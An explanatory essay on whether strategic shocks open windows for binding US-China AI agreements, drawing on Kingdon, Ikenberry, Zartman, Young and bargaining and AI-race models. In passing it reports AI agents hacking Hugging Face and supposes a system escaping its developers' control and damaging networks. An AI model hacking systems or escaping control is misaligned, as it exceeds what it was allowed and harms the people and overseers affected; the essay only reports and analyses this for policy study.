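# Windows of opportunity for international AI agreements after strategic shocks

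## What the claim says, and why AI agreements are hard to reach

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are agreements between governments about how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, build and use AI systems. Few existing agreements impose restrictions, and most deal with transparency, risk classification or voluntary promises. Some researchers think it may take a crisis to change this. They claim that a sudden shock can briefly make governments willing to conclude binding agreements on AI that they would refuse at other times. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes a "narrow opening" that an AI crisis could create.

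The US-China summit of September 2026 is a useful test case because it followed a summer in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for messages about serious incidents, but not to a treaty. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel. Whether the shock led to an agreement depends on what one means by a shock, a window and an agreement.

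### The terms

A strategic shock is a sudden event that changes what states believe about their security, their relative power or the dangers of a technology. A large accident would qualify, and so would a laboratory result that put one country far ahead.

A window of opportunity is a limited period in which states are more likely to conclude an agreement than they were before it or will be after it. Because the definition is only comparative, an agreement can still be unlikely during a window. For example, a shock that raises the chance of a treaty from 1% to 5% opens a window if the chance later falls back.

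A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, unlike declarations, dialogues and voluntary pledges. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. This understanding may matter politically, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains it, so there is no published text to comply with. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

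Even a proper treaty becomes binding in stages. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording and commits nobody to the treaty's terms. Governments then sign it, which usually signals that they intend to join and obliges them not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. Ratification is the step by which a state formally consents to be bound, and it often runs through a legislature: for a treaty in the American constitutional sense, two thirds of the Senate must agree. The treaty enters into force once it has met the conditions in its own text, typically a set number of ratifications. (There are shortcuts. Some agreements bind on signature, and US presidents conclude many without the Senate.)

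These stages can be decades apart. In September 1996, the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the United States signed it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and the treaty is still not in force because its text requires ratification by 44 named states. A window of a few months after an AI shock might therefore be long enough for adoption and perhaps signature, but not for ratification, which would depend on later politics.

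In the study of bargaining, a party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement, and the zone of possible agreement is the set of terms that every party prefers to its outside option. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all the others. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Each side cares about orders of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 10,000. Each side's outside option is to race for the advantage, and that gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. Both sides therefore prefer any split of the 10,000 units that gives each of them more than 100, so the zone covers shares between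 1% and 99%.

Even a zone that large does not guarantee a deal. Once one side becomes confident that it could take nearly everything, it has a strong reason to break its promise, and no higher authority can stop it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal can therefore be "blocked" either because no terms are acceptable to both sides, or because such terms exist but neither side can be held to its promises. A shock that makes racing look worse helps with the first problem, but does not by itself make either side more trustworthy.

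### Three uncertainties and three routes

People often say that AI creates "strategic uncertainty", and the phrase covers three different things.

One factor is uncertainty about who will lead. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a UN scientific panel showing that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Yet Davidson, who thinks US companies will probably build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), still calls it "genuinely unclear" in *Tom Davidson's Shortform* which country will get there first.

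Uncertainty about what the technology will do also makes agreement hard. The same UN panel estimated that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. Over two years, a four-month doubling gives 64-fold growth and a seven-month doubling gives about 11-fold. A treaty would have to deal with very different capabilities in the two cases, and the estimate doesn't cover whether methods of controlling the agents will keep up.

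Finally, governments do not know what their rivals intend. Washington has to guess how Beijing judges the pace of AI progress and its own chances of catching up. According to Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, whether China races or holds back will depend partly on that judgement.

A shock could lead to an agreement by three routes, and they draw on these uncertainties in different ways.

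A shock can help bring about an agreement through shared alarm, by making several governments fear the same harm at once. In May 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the security worries around Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had released only to a limited group, were a sign that the US and Chinese governments should start talking about risk. Even they did not want the governments to negotiate specific outcomes in those talks.

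Under a veil of uncertainty, states accept even-handed rules because none knows whom the rules will favour. In the Forethought example, neither power would offer an even split if it knew it would win, so the essay describes such deals as ones that states must make "early or never".

The remaining route is a change in incentives or power that makes competition less attractive, or agreement more attractive, to states that had blocked a deal. The policy writer Anton Leicht gives the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example in his March 2025 essay, *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. By his account, arguments about the waste of a naval arms race had achieved nothing, and the treaty came when Britain could no longer afford the race and the Americans had little need for more ships. It did not depend on fear or on uncertainty about who was ahead. However, the treaty is an awkward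 example of an agreement after a shock, because the First World War had ended about four years earlier and running out of money is a gradual process.

The routes can also interfere with each other. Alarm works best when governments become more certain that a technology is dangerous, while the veil works only as long as they stay unsure who will lead. A demonstration of a hugely capable American system, for example, could both frighten Beijing and end the uncertainty about who will lead. Doubt about a rival's intentions probably makes agreement harder on every route. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes how a hedge that one side considers reasonable looks like aggression to the other.

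### The chain of premises

The claim about windows is really five claims in a row:

1. In normal times, something blocks agreement.
2. A shock removes the block.
3. The change is temporary.
4. States can conclude a deal before the change wears off.
5. The deal outlasts the window.

If the change turns out to be permanent, there is no window, but the prospects for treaties are better. The other four all have to hold for a shock to produce a lasting agreement. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. The 80% is only illustrative, but all four holding is less likely than any one of them holding.

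Governments can evidently sign agreements about AI without a shock. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier had proposed in 2025, well before the summer's incidents. But governments have not reached an agreement that limits the most advanced systems and binds both the United States and China, which build most of them. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign of an AI arms control agreement" between the two countries, and that seems right.

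The two main accounts differ on how much a shock can achieve. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could bring rapid, binding international change if governments have prepared for it. They argue that crises speed up decisions and weaken vetoes, but that these openings close as attention fades and interests become entrenched. Leicht expects many small opportunities rather than one big one, each producing a narrow deal on whatever has just gone wrong. His model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country. He considers it far more effective than many other efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, but concedes that it did not last.

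The hardest part of the claim to test is that the agreement would have failed without the shock, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Researchers therefore need more than a treaty that followed a disaster. They need some reason to think the deal was stuck beforehand, ideally a record of the same governments refusing similar terms. They also have to rule out that the shock only changed the timing of an agreement that was already coming.

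Incidents and diplomacy could rise together because of a common cause, even if neither affected the other. Fast AI progress leads to more incidents and also makes presidents more interested in AI.

These problems apply to the September summit, and one summit cannot settle whether the hack made the difference. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) observed in May, before the Hugging Face hack, that both governments already treated AI governance as a legitimate subject for diplomacy. A dialogue might therefore have come in the autumn even without the hack. It is also possible that Mythos was the real shock and the hack only added to it.

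The Chatham House case studies do not settle the question either, because all three (the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19) start from a crisis. They can help explain why some responses to crises go better than others, but learning how much the crises themselves contributed would require studying quiet periods too.

### What blocks agreement in normal times

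Leicht and the Chatham House paper list much the same obstacles. Their agreement should count for a bit less because the paper is not independent of Leicht's work. It cites his blog, and its passages on secret models and unaware diplomats closely resemble his essay from a year earlier.

American incentives come first in both. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and could restrain them by passing a law. Leicht adds that it wants things such as factories, bases and help with export controls from other countries, but hardly anything on AI itself. It can therefore do well without an agreement. It also has no domestic rulebook to offer other countries. According to Tanner and colleagues, the executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and the order expressly says it does not create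 a licensing requirement.

This argument goes too far if it means that the United States has nothing to gain. American law does not bind Chinese laboratories, so if a dangerous model from Shenzhen can cause damage in Ohio, only an arrangement with China or a very good defence will help. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy counts stopping non-state actors from releasing dangerous models as an interest that both countries share. The better version of the point is that Washington has so far valued its lead more than it has feared the harm. Trump said as much after Shenzhen, when he proposed joint safeguards with China and declared in the same press conference that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

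Wilkinson and colleagues see secrecy as the main obstacle for China. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. Verification, or checking that the other parties comply, could require outsiders to examine those weights and the training process, which Wilkinson and colleagues think Beijing cannot accept. Leicht thinks the problem applies to both powers. He lists further drawbacks: oversight of chip imports (including smuggled chips, in China's case), delays before release, and disclosure of facts such as how much computing power went into a model. Earlier agreements on civilian technology mostly avoided sharing anything relevant to security. An AI agreement probably could not avoid this, which makes it look more like disarmament, where success has been rare.

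AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes that verification is such a barrier, arguing that inspections of whole laboratories could robustly enforce even fine-grained limits on AI development. Leicht's essay does not address that proposal but offers a possible reply. He grants that researchers have made progress toward making verification technically possible, but says the trouble is getting deeply suspicious governments to trust it. The two positions are compatible, because inspections might work well and still reveal more than either side is willing to show. A shock could change how much secrecy governments will give up for safety, but it cannot supply inspectors or methods that do not exist yet.

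The last obstacle is that governments disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht's evidence is the American "diffusion framework", a plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. It put India in the second tier and split the EU between tiers. He argues that if those governments had believed AI would decide their security and prosperity, they would have contested their placement with threats and top-level meetings, which they mostly didn't do. States that disagree this much about AI's importance will not put the same effort into a negotiation or accept the same trade-offs.

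This obstacle has shifted since he wrote. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had to be persuaded to give AI its own cabinet minister, but by December 2026 he was amazed at how much more important the issue had become in his four months in office, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of Politico's reporting.

That may not make an agreement easier to reach. Leicht warns that every time a government starts taking AI seriously, it revises what it wants. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a marginal subject, and it nearly failed when AI became a mainstream issue halfway through and heads of government took over from the advisers who had struck the earlier bargains. A shock would make all governments take AI seriously suddenly and at the same time. It could persuade them that AI is dangerous enough to need a treaty, or just as easily that AI is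 too valuable to let anyone else win.

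## Political theories of how windows open and close

Political scientists have long studied why some shocks lead to new rules and others don't. Five of their theories bear on AI agreements, though they were developed to explain American lawmaking, the history of institutions, peace settlements, mediation in wars, and environmental treaties. The theories conflict on whether governments find it easier to agree when they know who is strongest, a question that matters a lot for AI.

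### Focusing events and the three streams

John Kingdon studied how subjects reach the agenda of the US federal government, mostly through interviews about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three streams that run largely independently of each other. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists draft solutions and argue over them, often years before anyone in power wants one. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and the public mood. A window opens when a new problem or a political change makes officials receptive. Somebody then has to attach a worked-out solution to the problem while the politicians are still willing, or the opportunity is lost.

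Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, concentrated on a particular place or community, and known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in March 1989 fits this definition. Bills on liability for oil spills had been stuck in Congress since the 1970s, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the wreck. Disasters led to less policy change where nobody had organised around the problem. Birkland found a community of scientists and engineers who used earthquakes to press for better policy, but no comparable group for hurricanes.

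An alarming result inside an AI laboratory might not count as a focusing event, because the government could know about it months before the public does. Treaties also require the streams to meet in several capitals at once, a difficulty Kingdon didn't need to consider. If two governments are each receptive a quarter of the time, independently of each other, both will be receptive at once only a sixteenth of the time. A shock that alarms both can make them receptive at the same time, which is probably the best argument for the shared-alarm route.

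### Critical junctures

Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen focused more on lasting effects. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), they argued that institutions constrain political choices most of the time, but that these constraints sometimes loosen temporarily. During these critical junctures, more options become possible, and the decisions of a few powerful people have a much larger effect than usual. A juncture ends when the constraints tighten again, typically because the decision-makers have settled on an option and others start adapting to it. A juncture can last years, as long as its consequences last much longer.

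For Capoccia and Kelemen, a critical juncture does not have to produce change. Governments can seriously consider several options and then keep their existing arrangement. A crisis that produced no treaty may therefore still have been a window.

The theory describes windows better than it explains them, because it doesn't specify what loosens the constraints or which way the decision will go. After an AI shock, the US government might launch a national crash programme instead of negotiating. The programme would soon have a budget, thousands of staff and members of Congress who depend on it, so it could be as hard to undo as a treaty.

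### Settlements after major wars

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) gives a more definite account of why a powerful state would accept limits. It compares the settlements after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. Ikenberry argued that a great war destroys the existing order and leaves one state much stronger than the rest. That state could dominate the others, but they would resist, and overcoming their resistance would drain its resources. It also expects its advantage to shrink as they recover. It therefore has a reason to offer a bargain in which it accepts institutions that restrain its power now, giving the weaker states some protection against being dominated or abandoned. In return, they accept an order that will still suit it after its advantage has shrunk.

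The window for agreement after a shock closes as states recover and settle into new routines, which are then harder to change. Domestic politics can close it sooner, as when the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles and with it American membership in the League of Nations, which President Wilson had championed.

Ikenberry's reasoning is nearly the reverse of the veil of uncertainty, under which a side stops sharing once it knows it will win. He argues that a winner shares because it doesn't expect to stay on top. Both can be right, depending on how long the lead lasts. A country with an 18-month lead in AI might want to lock in rules before others catch up. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would not have that reason, because it wouldn't expect others to catch up.

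The bargain also depends on trust. Ikenberry thought democracies could more easily earn it because other states can see and influence how they make decisions. This advantage would be smaller if the important decisions were made inside secretive AI laboratories.

### Ripeness

I. William Zartman had developed the idea of ripeness since the 1980s to explain why warring parties start negotiating when they do, and he reviewed it in *Ripeness* (2000). In his account, parties negotiate seriously once they see themselves in a mutually hurting stalemate, meaning that neither can win by escalating and the deadlock hurts both more than they are willing to bear. They must also see a way out, which requires no specific solution, only the belief that a negotiated one is possible and that the other side is looking for it too. A recent or narrowly avoided catastrophe can make the pain harder to ignore.

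In Zartman's theory of ripeness, the window for negotiation closes if one side finds a new way to win, if the pain of the conflict eases, or if the parties stop believing in a negotiated solution. Zartman considered ripeness necessary for serious talks but not sufficient, and he acknowledged that pain sometimes makes people more determined to resist.

The AI race in 2026 does not look ripe for an agreement. It is expensive, but investors and companies are willingly paying for much of it, and Trump talks about winning, as one would expect of a leader who sees a route to victory. Accidents could change this only if they harmed both countries and each concluded that winning would not stop the harm.

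### Institutional bargaining

Only Oran Young's theory includes both a veil of uncertainty and shocks. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), Young tried to explain why governments manage to set up joint rules for some cross-border problems but fail with others that look similar. ("Regime" is the field's word for the rules and procedures that govern states' behaviour on one issue, usually with a treaty at the centre.)

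Young thought that uncertainty helps negotiators. Most models of bargaining assume that the parties know the zone of possible agreement and haggle over where in it to settle, but he thought negotiators seldom know this much. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) set out his reasoning in their review *Interests, Power, Knowledge*. Governments are often unsure what their options are, what those options would lead to, and even how the results would affect their core interests. They can't fight over shares of a benefit whose size nobody knows, so they put more effort into finding arrangements that leave everyone better off. International rules are also hard to change, so a government that cannot foresee its future position has reason to choose rules it could live with in many positions. Rules that heavily favour one side have little chance in any case, because every party can usually refuse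 them.

In *Political leadership and regime formation*, Young (1991) distinguished this veil from the philosopher John Rawls's better-known one, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Young's negotiators know whom they represent but can't predict how a particular arrangement will affect them over time.

The longer an agreement is meant to last, the harder it is for governments to predict how it will affect them. The United States could estimate fairly well how much it would lose from a six-month pause in AI development, but nobody could do the same for a rule meant to last thirty years. The veil of uncertainty is therefore thinnest for the quick, temporary deals that governments are most likely to have time for after a shock.

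Young derived six hypotheses from his model:

1. Bargaining can succeed only if the issue suits a contract among the parties and imperfect information keeps a veil of uncertainty in place.
2. It can succeed only if at least one available option seems equitable to all participants.
3. A salient solution, meaning one that is simple or familiar, makes success more likely.
4. So do clear and effective ways of securing compliance.
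5. So do exogenous shocks or crises, meaning ones that come from outside the negotiations.
6. Bargaining is likely to succeed if effective leadership emerges, and will fail if it doesn't.

Young thought the veil of uncertainty was necessary for agreement, while a shock only improves the odds. If he is right, a shock that removes the veil should leave governments less able to agree, however frightened they are.

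In Young's account, shocks help by drawing negotiators' attention back to what they have in common after the talks have bogged down, as the discovery of the ozone hole did in 1985. This is compatible with Zartman's view that a stalemate is useful, because Zartman meant a deadlock in the conflict itself, which makes the parties want to talk, while Young wanted to break a deadlock in the talks.

Young also noted that shocks may affect existing agreements differently from new ones. A shock that reveals a serious danger can discredit the agreement that was supposed to deal with it. For example, the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol that would have extended the treaty on northern fur seals. Young says many people attributed the refusal to a sharp fall in seal numbers and to animal-rights advocates who thought the treaty inadequate.

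Young (1991) distinguished three kinds of individual leader. Structural leaders turn their country's material power into bargaining leverage, entrepreneurial leaders broker deals and devise new options, and intellectual leaders change how others understand the problem. He thought success required at least two of the three.

Young and Gail Osherenko tested these and several other hypotheses on environmental and resource issues in the Arctic. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, the project used six case studies and found evidence against only two hypotheses, each in a single case. Hasenclever and colleagues call the results "quite encouraging", which is fair for the necessary conditions, because one agreement reached without a veil would have refuted the hypothesis that a veil is necessary.

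The test provides much less evidence about shocks. Showing that shocks make agreement more likely requires knowing how often failure followed them, and only one of the six cases, on Arctic haze, ended without a regime. Even if a shock had preceded every success, there would be too few failures for comparison. Hasenclever and colleagues likewise complain that the field had studied far too few cases where states failed to agree.

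Young later seemed less sure about necessary conditions. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995) wrote in *The Study of International Regimes* that the search for them was likely to prove "frustrating and relatively fruitless", because states can reach the same kind of agreement in several ways. A dominant state may supply the rules, or near-equals may strike a deal, whether they are unsure who will gain or know exactly what is at stake. This leaves room for agreements like those Ikenberry describes, which don't require a veil of uncertainty.

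There is good reason to doubt that the theory transfers to AI. Stephen Krasner, whose objection Hasenclever and colleagues report, argued that the main difficulty in international politics is usually choosing among several deals that would benefit everyone. Each side prefers a different deal, and power determines which one they adopt. Levy and colleagues reply that this is misleading when regimes are being formed, because negotiators are still discovering what deals are possible. Their reply seems plausible for the ozone layer, but less so for a cap on computing power, where both governments could work out within days who would lose more.

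The other reason is that Young's evidence comes from natural resources and the environment. He stated in a footnote that these presumably do not differ fundamentally from other subjects. But Hasenclever and colleagues report that when Manfred Efinger and Michael Zürn examined conflicts between the Eastern and Western blocs, the kind of issue explained a great deal about whether the two sides reached agreements. The data supported Efinger and Zürn's hypothesis that agreement is especially hard over goods that states value relative to what their rivals have, such as weapons, and easier over goods they value for their own sake. AI offers both kinds of goods. A cure for cancer is worth the same to an American patient whether or not China has one too, but an advantage in cyberattacks is valuable only because the other side lacks it.

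### When one country reveals what it can do

Suppose an American laboratory unexpectedly demonstrates a system that can break into almost any military network, and Chinese laboratories appear to be a year or more behind. In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream rises in both capitals, but the alarm is only partly shared. Beijing fears the American system, while Washington, which has a new weapon in the meantime, fears the day China builds its own.

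The demonstration also reduces uncertainty about who will lead. This weakens the veil that Young considered necessary, because all the negotiators would now see any limit on such systems as a limit on the American advantage. Other uncertainties remain or get worse. Nobody knows what the next system will do, and Beijing has more reason to worry about American intentions. Zartman would see no stalemate, since one side has just found a way to win.

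A shock can give governments something new to fight over, even when they have a common interest in cooperating. *Resilience to exogenous shocks in environmental management regimes in the Arctic* describes how mackerel in the Northeast Atlantic greatly expanded their range, which led to difficulties in the quota negotiations among Norway, the EU, the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Greenland and Russia. All of these governments had an interest in not wiping out the fish, but the shift presumably also changed who could claim a larger share.

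Ikenberry's theory gives the most hope for an agreement in the American example, but only if Washington expects to lose its lead. If Chinese laboratories could copy the system within three months, the United States might offer restraint while it still had something to trade, but it would have much less reason to do so with a ten-year lead.

If the system escaped its developers' control and damaged networks in both countries, governments would instead learn that the technology is dangerous to its owners, and being ahead would look less valuable. The most useful shock for a treaty would show that AI is dangerous but reveal little about who is ahead, such as similar failures in American and Chinese systems in the same month.

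Unfortunately, such shocks may be uncommon. Whoever is ahead will usually build the first system capable of something alarming, so governments will often learn who leads from the same event that frightens them.

### How windows close

Attention usually fades first, for several reasons that Kingdon gave. The event drops out of the news, and officials who have pushed for action without success stop spending time on it. Officials may also feel that they have dealt with the problem because they have done something about it. A weak agreement can therefore close the window for a stronger one. The US-China dialogue of September 2026 could be an example, if it satisfied the demand for action without limiting anything.

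Those who can veto an agreement keep that legal power after a shock, but using it is politically risky while voters are frightened. Vetoes return as the fear subsides, which may happen before a treaty comes up for ratification.

Opposing interests regroup in the meantime, since companies need time to work out what a proposed rule would cost them and to find allies against it. Signing an agreement doesn't end this opposition. Levy and colleagues observe that when governments put an agreement into practice, those who expect to lose from it may try to have its provisions redefined.

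Leaders also change, though election dates are known in advance. If Young is right that agreements depend on particular individuals, a change of leader matters a great deal, because the successor may have the same interests but lack the predecessor's skill or commitment.

Uncertainty about which country will lead can end without any dramatic event, and the window can close as a result. Test results and chip supplies might gradually make it clear who is ahead, even while public alarm is still high. This kind of closure is the hardest to reverse, because another accident can bring attention back but cannot restore governments' uncertainty about who is ahead.

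Finally, a new crisis can displace the old one and close the window. The First World War did this to negotiations over the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard, though it also helped to open a later window. Several governments were negotiating rules for the archipelago when the war broke out in 1914. Levy and colleagues write that the war halted the effort for six years, and that the regime created in 1920 was radically different from the 1914 proposals.

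These mechanisms look especially serious given how long agreements normally take. Levy and colleagues note that it is not uncommon for two decades or more to pass after an issue reaches the international agenda before states agree on it. Few windows stay open that long, so a successful treaty probably passes through several, with slow work in between. A shock is most useful when only the last step toward agreement remains.

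### Recognising a window before it closes

The main objection to these theories is that people recognise windows only after someone has used them. If a treaty follows a crisis, they conclude that there was a window. If nothing follows, they conclude that there wasn't one or that it closed too soon. Used this way, the idea fits any outcome, so it can't predict whether a crisis will lead to a treaty.

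Some of these theories let researchers specify the conditions for a window beforehand and then check what happens. Birkland's criteria describe an event without mentioning its consequences. Zartman argued that researchers could find evidence of a hurting stalemate before talks began, for instance in leaders' statements that they could not win or could not bear the burden. Capoccia and Kelemen count near misses, so a window in their theory doesn't have to end in change.

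Young's hypotheses are harder to test than they first appear. It is easy to date a shock or check whether a proposal includes inspections. But it is hard to tell whether leadership is "effective" before it has had an effect, and the surest sign that every party considers a deal equitable is that they all accept it. To test the hypotheses, researchers would need to rate these conditions before they knew the outcome.

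Chance is a further problem. In the 1970s the Soviet Union wanted to appear cooperative during the broader East-West talks on European security. Levy and colleagues say this prompted several agreements, including the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution. The motive had nothing to do with air pollution, and they concede that such factors are hard to anticipate. The reply to the objection is therefore only half successful, because one can say in advance which conditions make agreement more likely, but often not when they will come together.

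Someone who looks only at treaties would probably also miss most windows. If a shock raises the chance of a treaty from 1% to 5%, 19 out of 20 such windows will end without one. Failures also provide little evidence about whether shocks matter. After 20 independent shocks of this kind, there would be a 36% chance of having no treaty, compared with 82% if the shocks had made no difference.

A fair test of these theories for AI would start within days of each shock. Researchers would record whether both governments describe the same danger, whether a draft text exists, whether one side has a lead that the other acknowledges, and whether anyone has a workable way to check compliance. They would then have to count the cases that looked promising but produced no agreement.

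## Formal models: does not knowing who will win help?

Young argued that negotiators agree more easily when they cannot foresee who will gain. Other researchers have put similar ideas into mathematical models, where one can change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. Such models can show which assumptions are needed for the veil of uncertainty to help, though they cannot predict what Washington and Beijing will do.

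### The resource-sharing example in full

In Forethought's example, the winner of the AI race gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, while an even split would give the United States and China 5,000 each.

Each side values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so 10,000 units are worth 4, 5,000 units about 3.7, and 1 unit 0. If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, racing is worth 4*p* to it and 4(1 − *p*) to China. At even odds, racing is worth 2 to each side, the same as 100 guaranteed units, while an even split would give each side 5,000.

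The United States prefers the even split as long as 4*p* is below 3.7, so its chance of winning, *p*, must be below about 0.92. China likewise prefers the split when its own chance is below about 0.92, so both prefer it when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92.

More generally, the United States needs at least 10^(4*p*) units to give up racing, and China needs at least 10^(4(1 − *p*)). Whatever remains of the 10,000 after meeting both demands is the surplus from a deal.

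| US chance of winning | US needs at least | China needs at least | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal is possible unless the winner is certain, but if the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would insist on 91% of everything. So in this example, as it becomes clearer who is ahead, an even-handed deal stops being possible long before a lopsided one does.

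Forethought also proves that the expected surplus shrinks as the two sides learn more. A rational government can't expect its estimate of the odds to move in a particular direction, because it would already have adjusted for that, so on average tomorrow's odds are the same as today's. But the surplus falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance toward even.

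Suppose the US chance is 80%, and a test next month will move it to either 65% or 95%, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units today. After the test it will be 9,577 if the chance falls to 65% and 3,689 if it rises to 95%, an average of 6,633. Waiting for the result therefore lowers the expected surplus by about 1,776 units. Waiting lowers it from any starting odds, so even badly matched rivals should hurry to sign. The leader has a reason to hold out, but the side that is behind can offer it a larger share to sign now.

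### Changing the assumptions

This result depends heavily on the logarithm. If each side valued every unit equally, racing at even odds would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, slightly more than the even split. At any other odds, one side would want even more. No split would satisfy both sides, because their demands add up to 10,001 units, one more than there is to divide. The extra unit is an accident of the chosen numbers, but even without it both sides would at best be indifferent between racing and a split, so they would have no reason to negotiate a treaty during a crisis.

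Milder risk aversion gives a result in between. If governments valued resources by their square root, both would accept an even split only if each side's chance of winning was between about 30% and 70%. Nobody knows which curve, if any, describes how the US government values resources.

The two sides also have to agree roughly on the odds. With logarithmic utility, if each side puts its own chance of winning at 95%, each demands 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no split can satisfy both. A deal is still possible with a fair amount of overconfidence, since at 90% each the demands add up to only 7,962. With square-root utility, no deal is possible once both sides rate their chances much above 70%.

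The danger of a disaster can make a deal worthwhile even for governments that are not risk-averse and value every unit equally. If racing carries a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, racing is worth a tenth less to each, and a deal has a surplus of 999 units. That surplus is the same whatever the odds of winning, so finding out who is ahead does not reduce it, although an even split suits both sides only if each has between about a 44% and 56% chance of winning. This is a simple version of the shared-alarm route, which works even when both sides know who is ahead.

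### Who keeps the promise?

So far the example has ignored the commitment problem. If each government expects, when it signs, that the winner will take everything anyway, the promise of 5,000 units is worth nothing, and they are back to a gamble worth 100. The problem is serious because the treaty matters most when somebody wants to break it.

The side that is falling behind may not wait to see whether the leader keeps its word. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 work for the point that rivals may attack to stop a technology from shifting power against them.

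If utility is logarithmic, the temptation to cheat is smaller than it looks. Going from 5,000 units to 10,000 adds only 0.3 to the leader's utility, while a failed grab that left it with 1 unit would subtract 3.7. The leader should therefore cheat only if it is more than about 92% sure of success. Unfortunately, a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would be more or less that sure.

Forethought offers several ways to hold such a deal together. One is balanced growth, in which the two powers expand in proportion and punish small violations before they become large. This would work only if each power could see what the other was building, cared enough about future cooperation, and was safe from any single decisive violation. The Soviet-American nuclear treaties worked roughly like this, with satellites and inspectors monitoring compliance. But a country might be able to build up the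 crucial AI technology in secret.

The two powers could also keep themselves vulnerable on purpose. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that neither superpower could expect to escape retaliation if it attacked. For AI, each side might leave the other a way to disable its systems, so that a leader would need a much bigger lead to gain from cheating. A large enough or well-hidden lead would still make cheating worthwhile.

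The more exotic option is to let AI systems enforce the agreement. A government could give them the power to retaliate against violations, or even to damage its own side if it broke the deal. The two powers could also jointly build an AI-controlled force to police them both. These systems might make promises far more credible, but each government would have to be convinced that the other's system did what its owner claimed. The systems would also be untested when they mattered most, and the officials in charge may find them too strange.

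Expiry dates are the most ordinary of the proposals. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth to them. A short deal requires less trust. However, if one side has pulled ahead by the renewal date, the new terms will reflect its lead, so both sides have a reason to race beforehand. Forethought is more hopeful than not about enforcement, though fairly unsure. That seems a bit generous, since most of the mechanisms do not exist, although the older ones did work for nuclear weapons.

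### Races without a treaty

Other models describe how dangerous the race becomes without an agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's does.

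Suppose two teams have the maximum enmity of 1, so that each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, and capability ranges from 0 to 2. Under the model's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both.

A team that doesn't know who is ahead already has an equal chance of winning, so cutting corners on safety mostly endangers a win it might have had safely. A team that privately knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. When every team's position is public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader has to lower its safety level to stay ahead.

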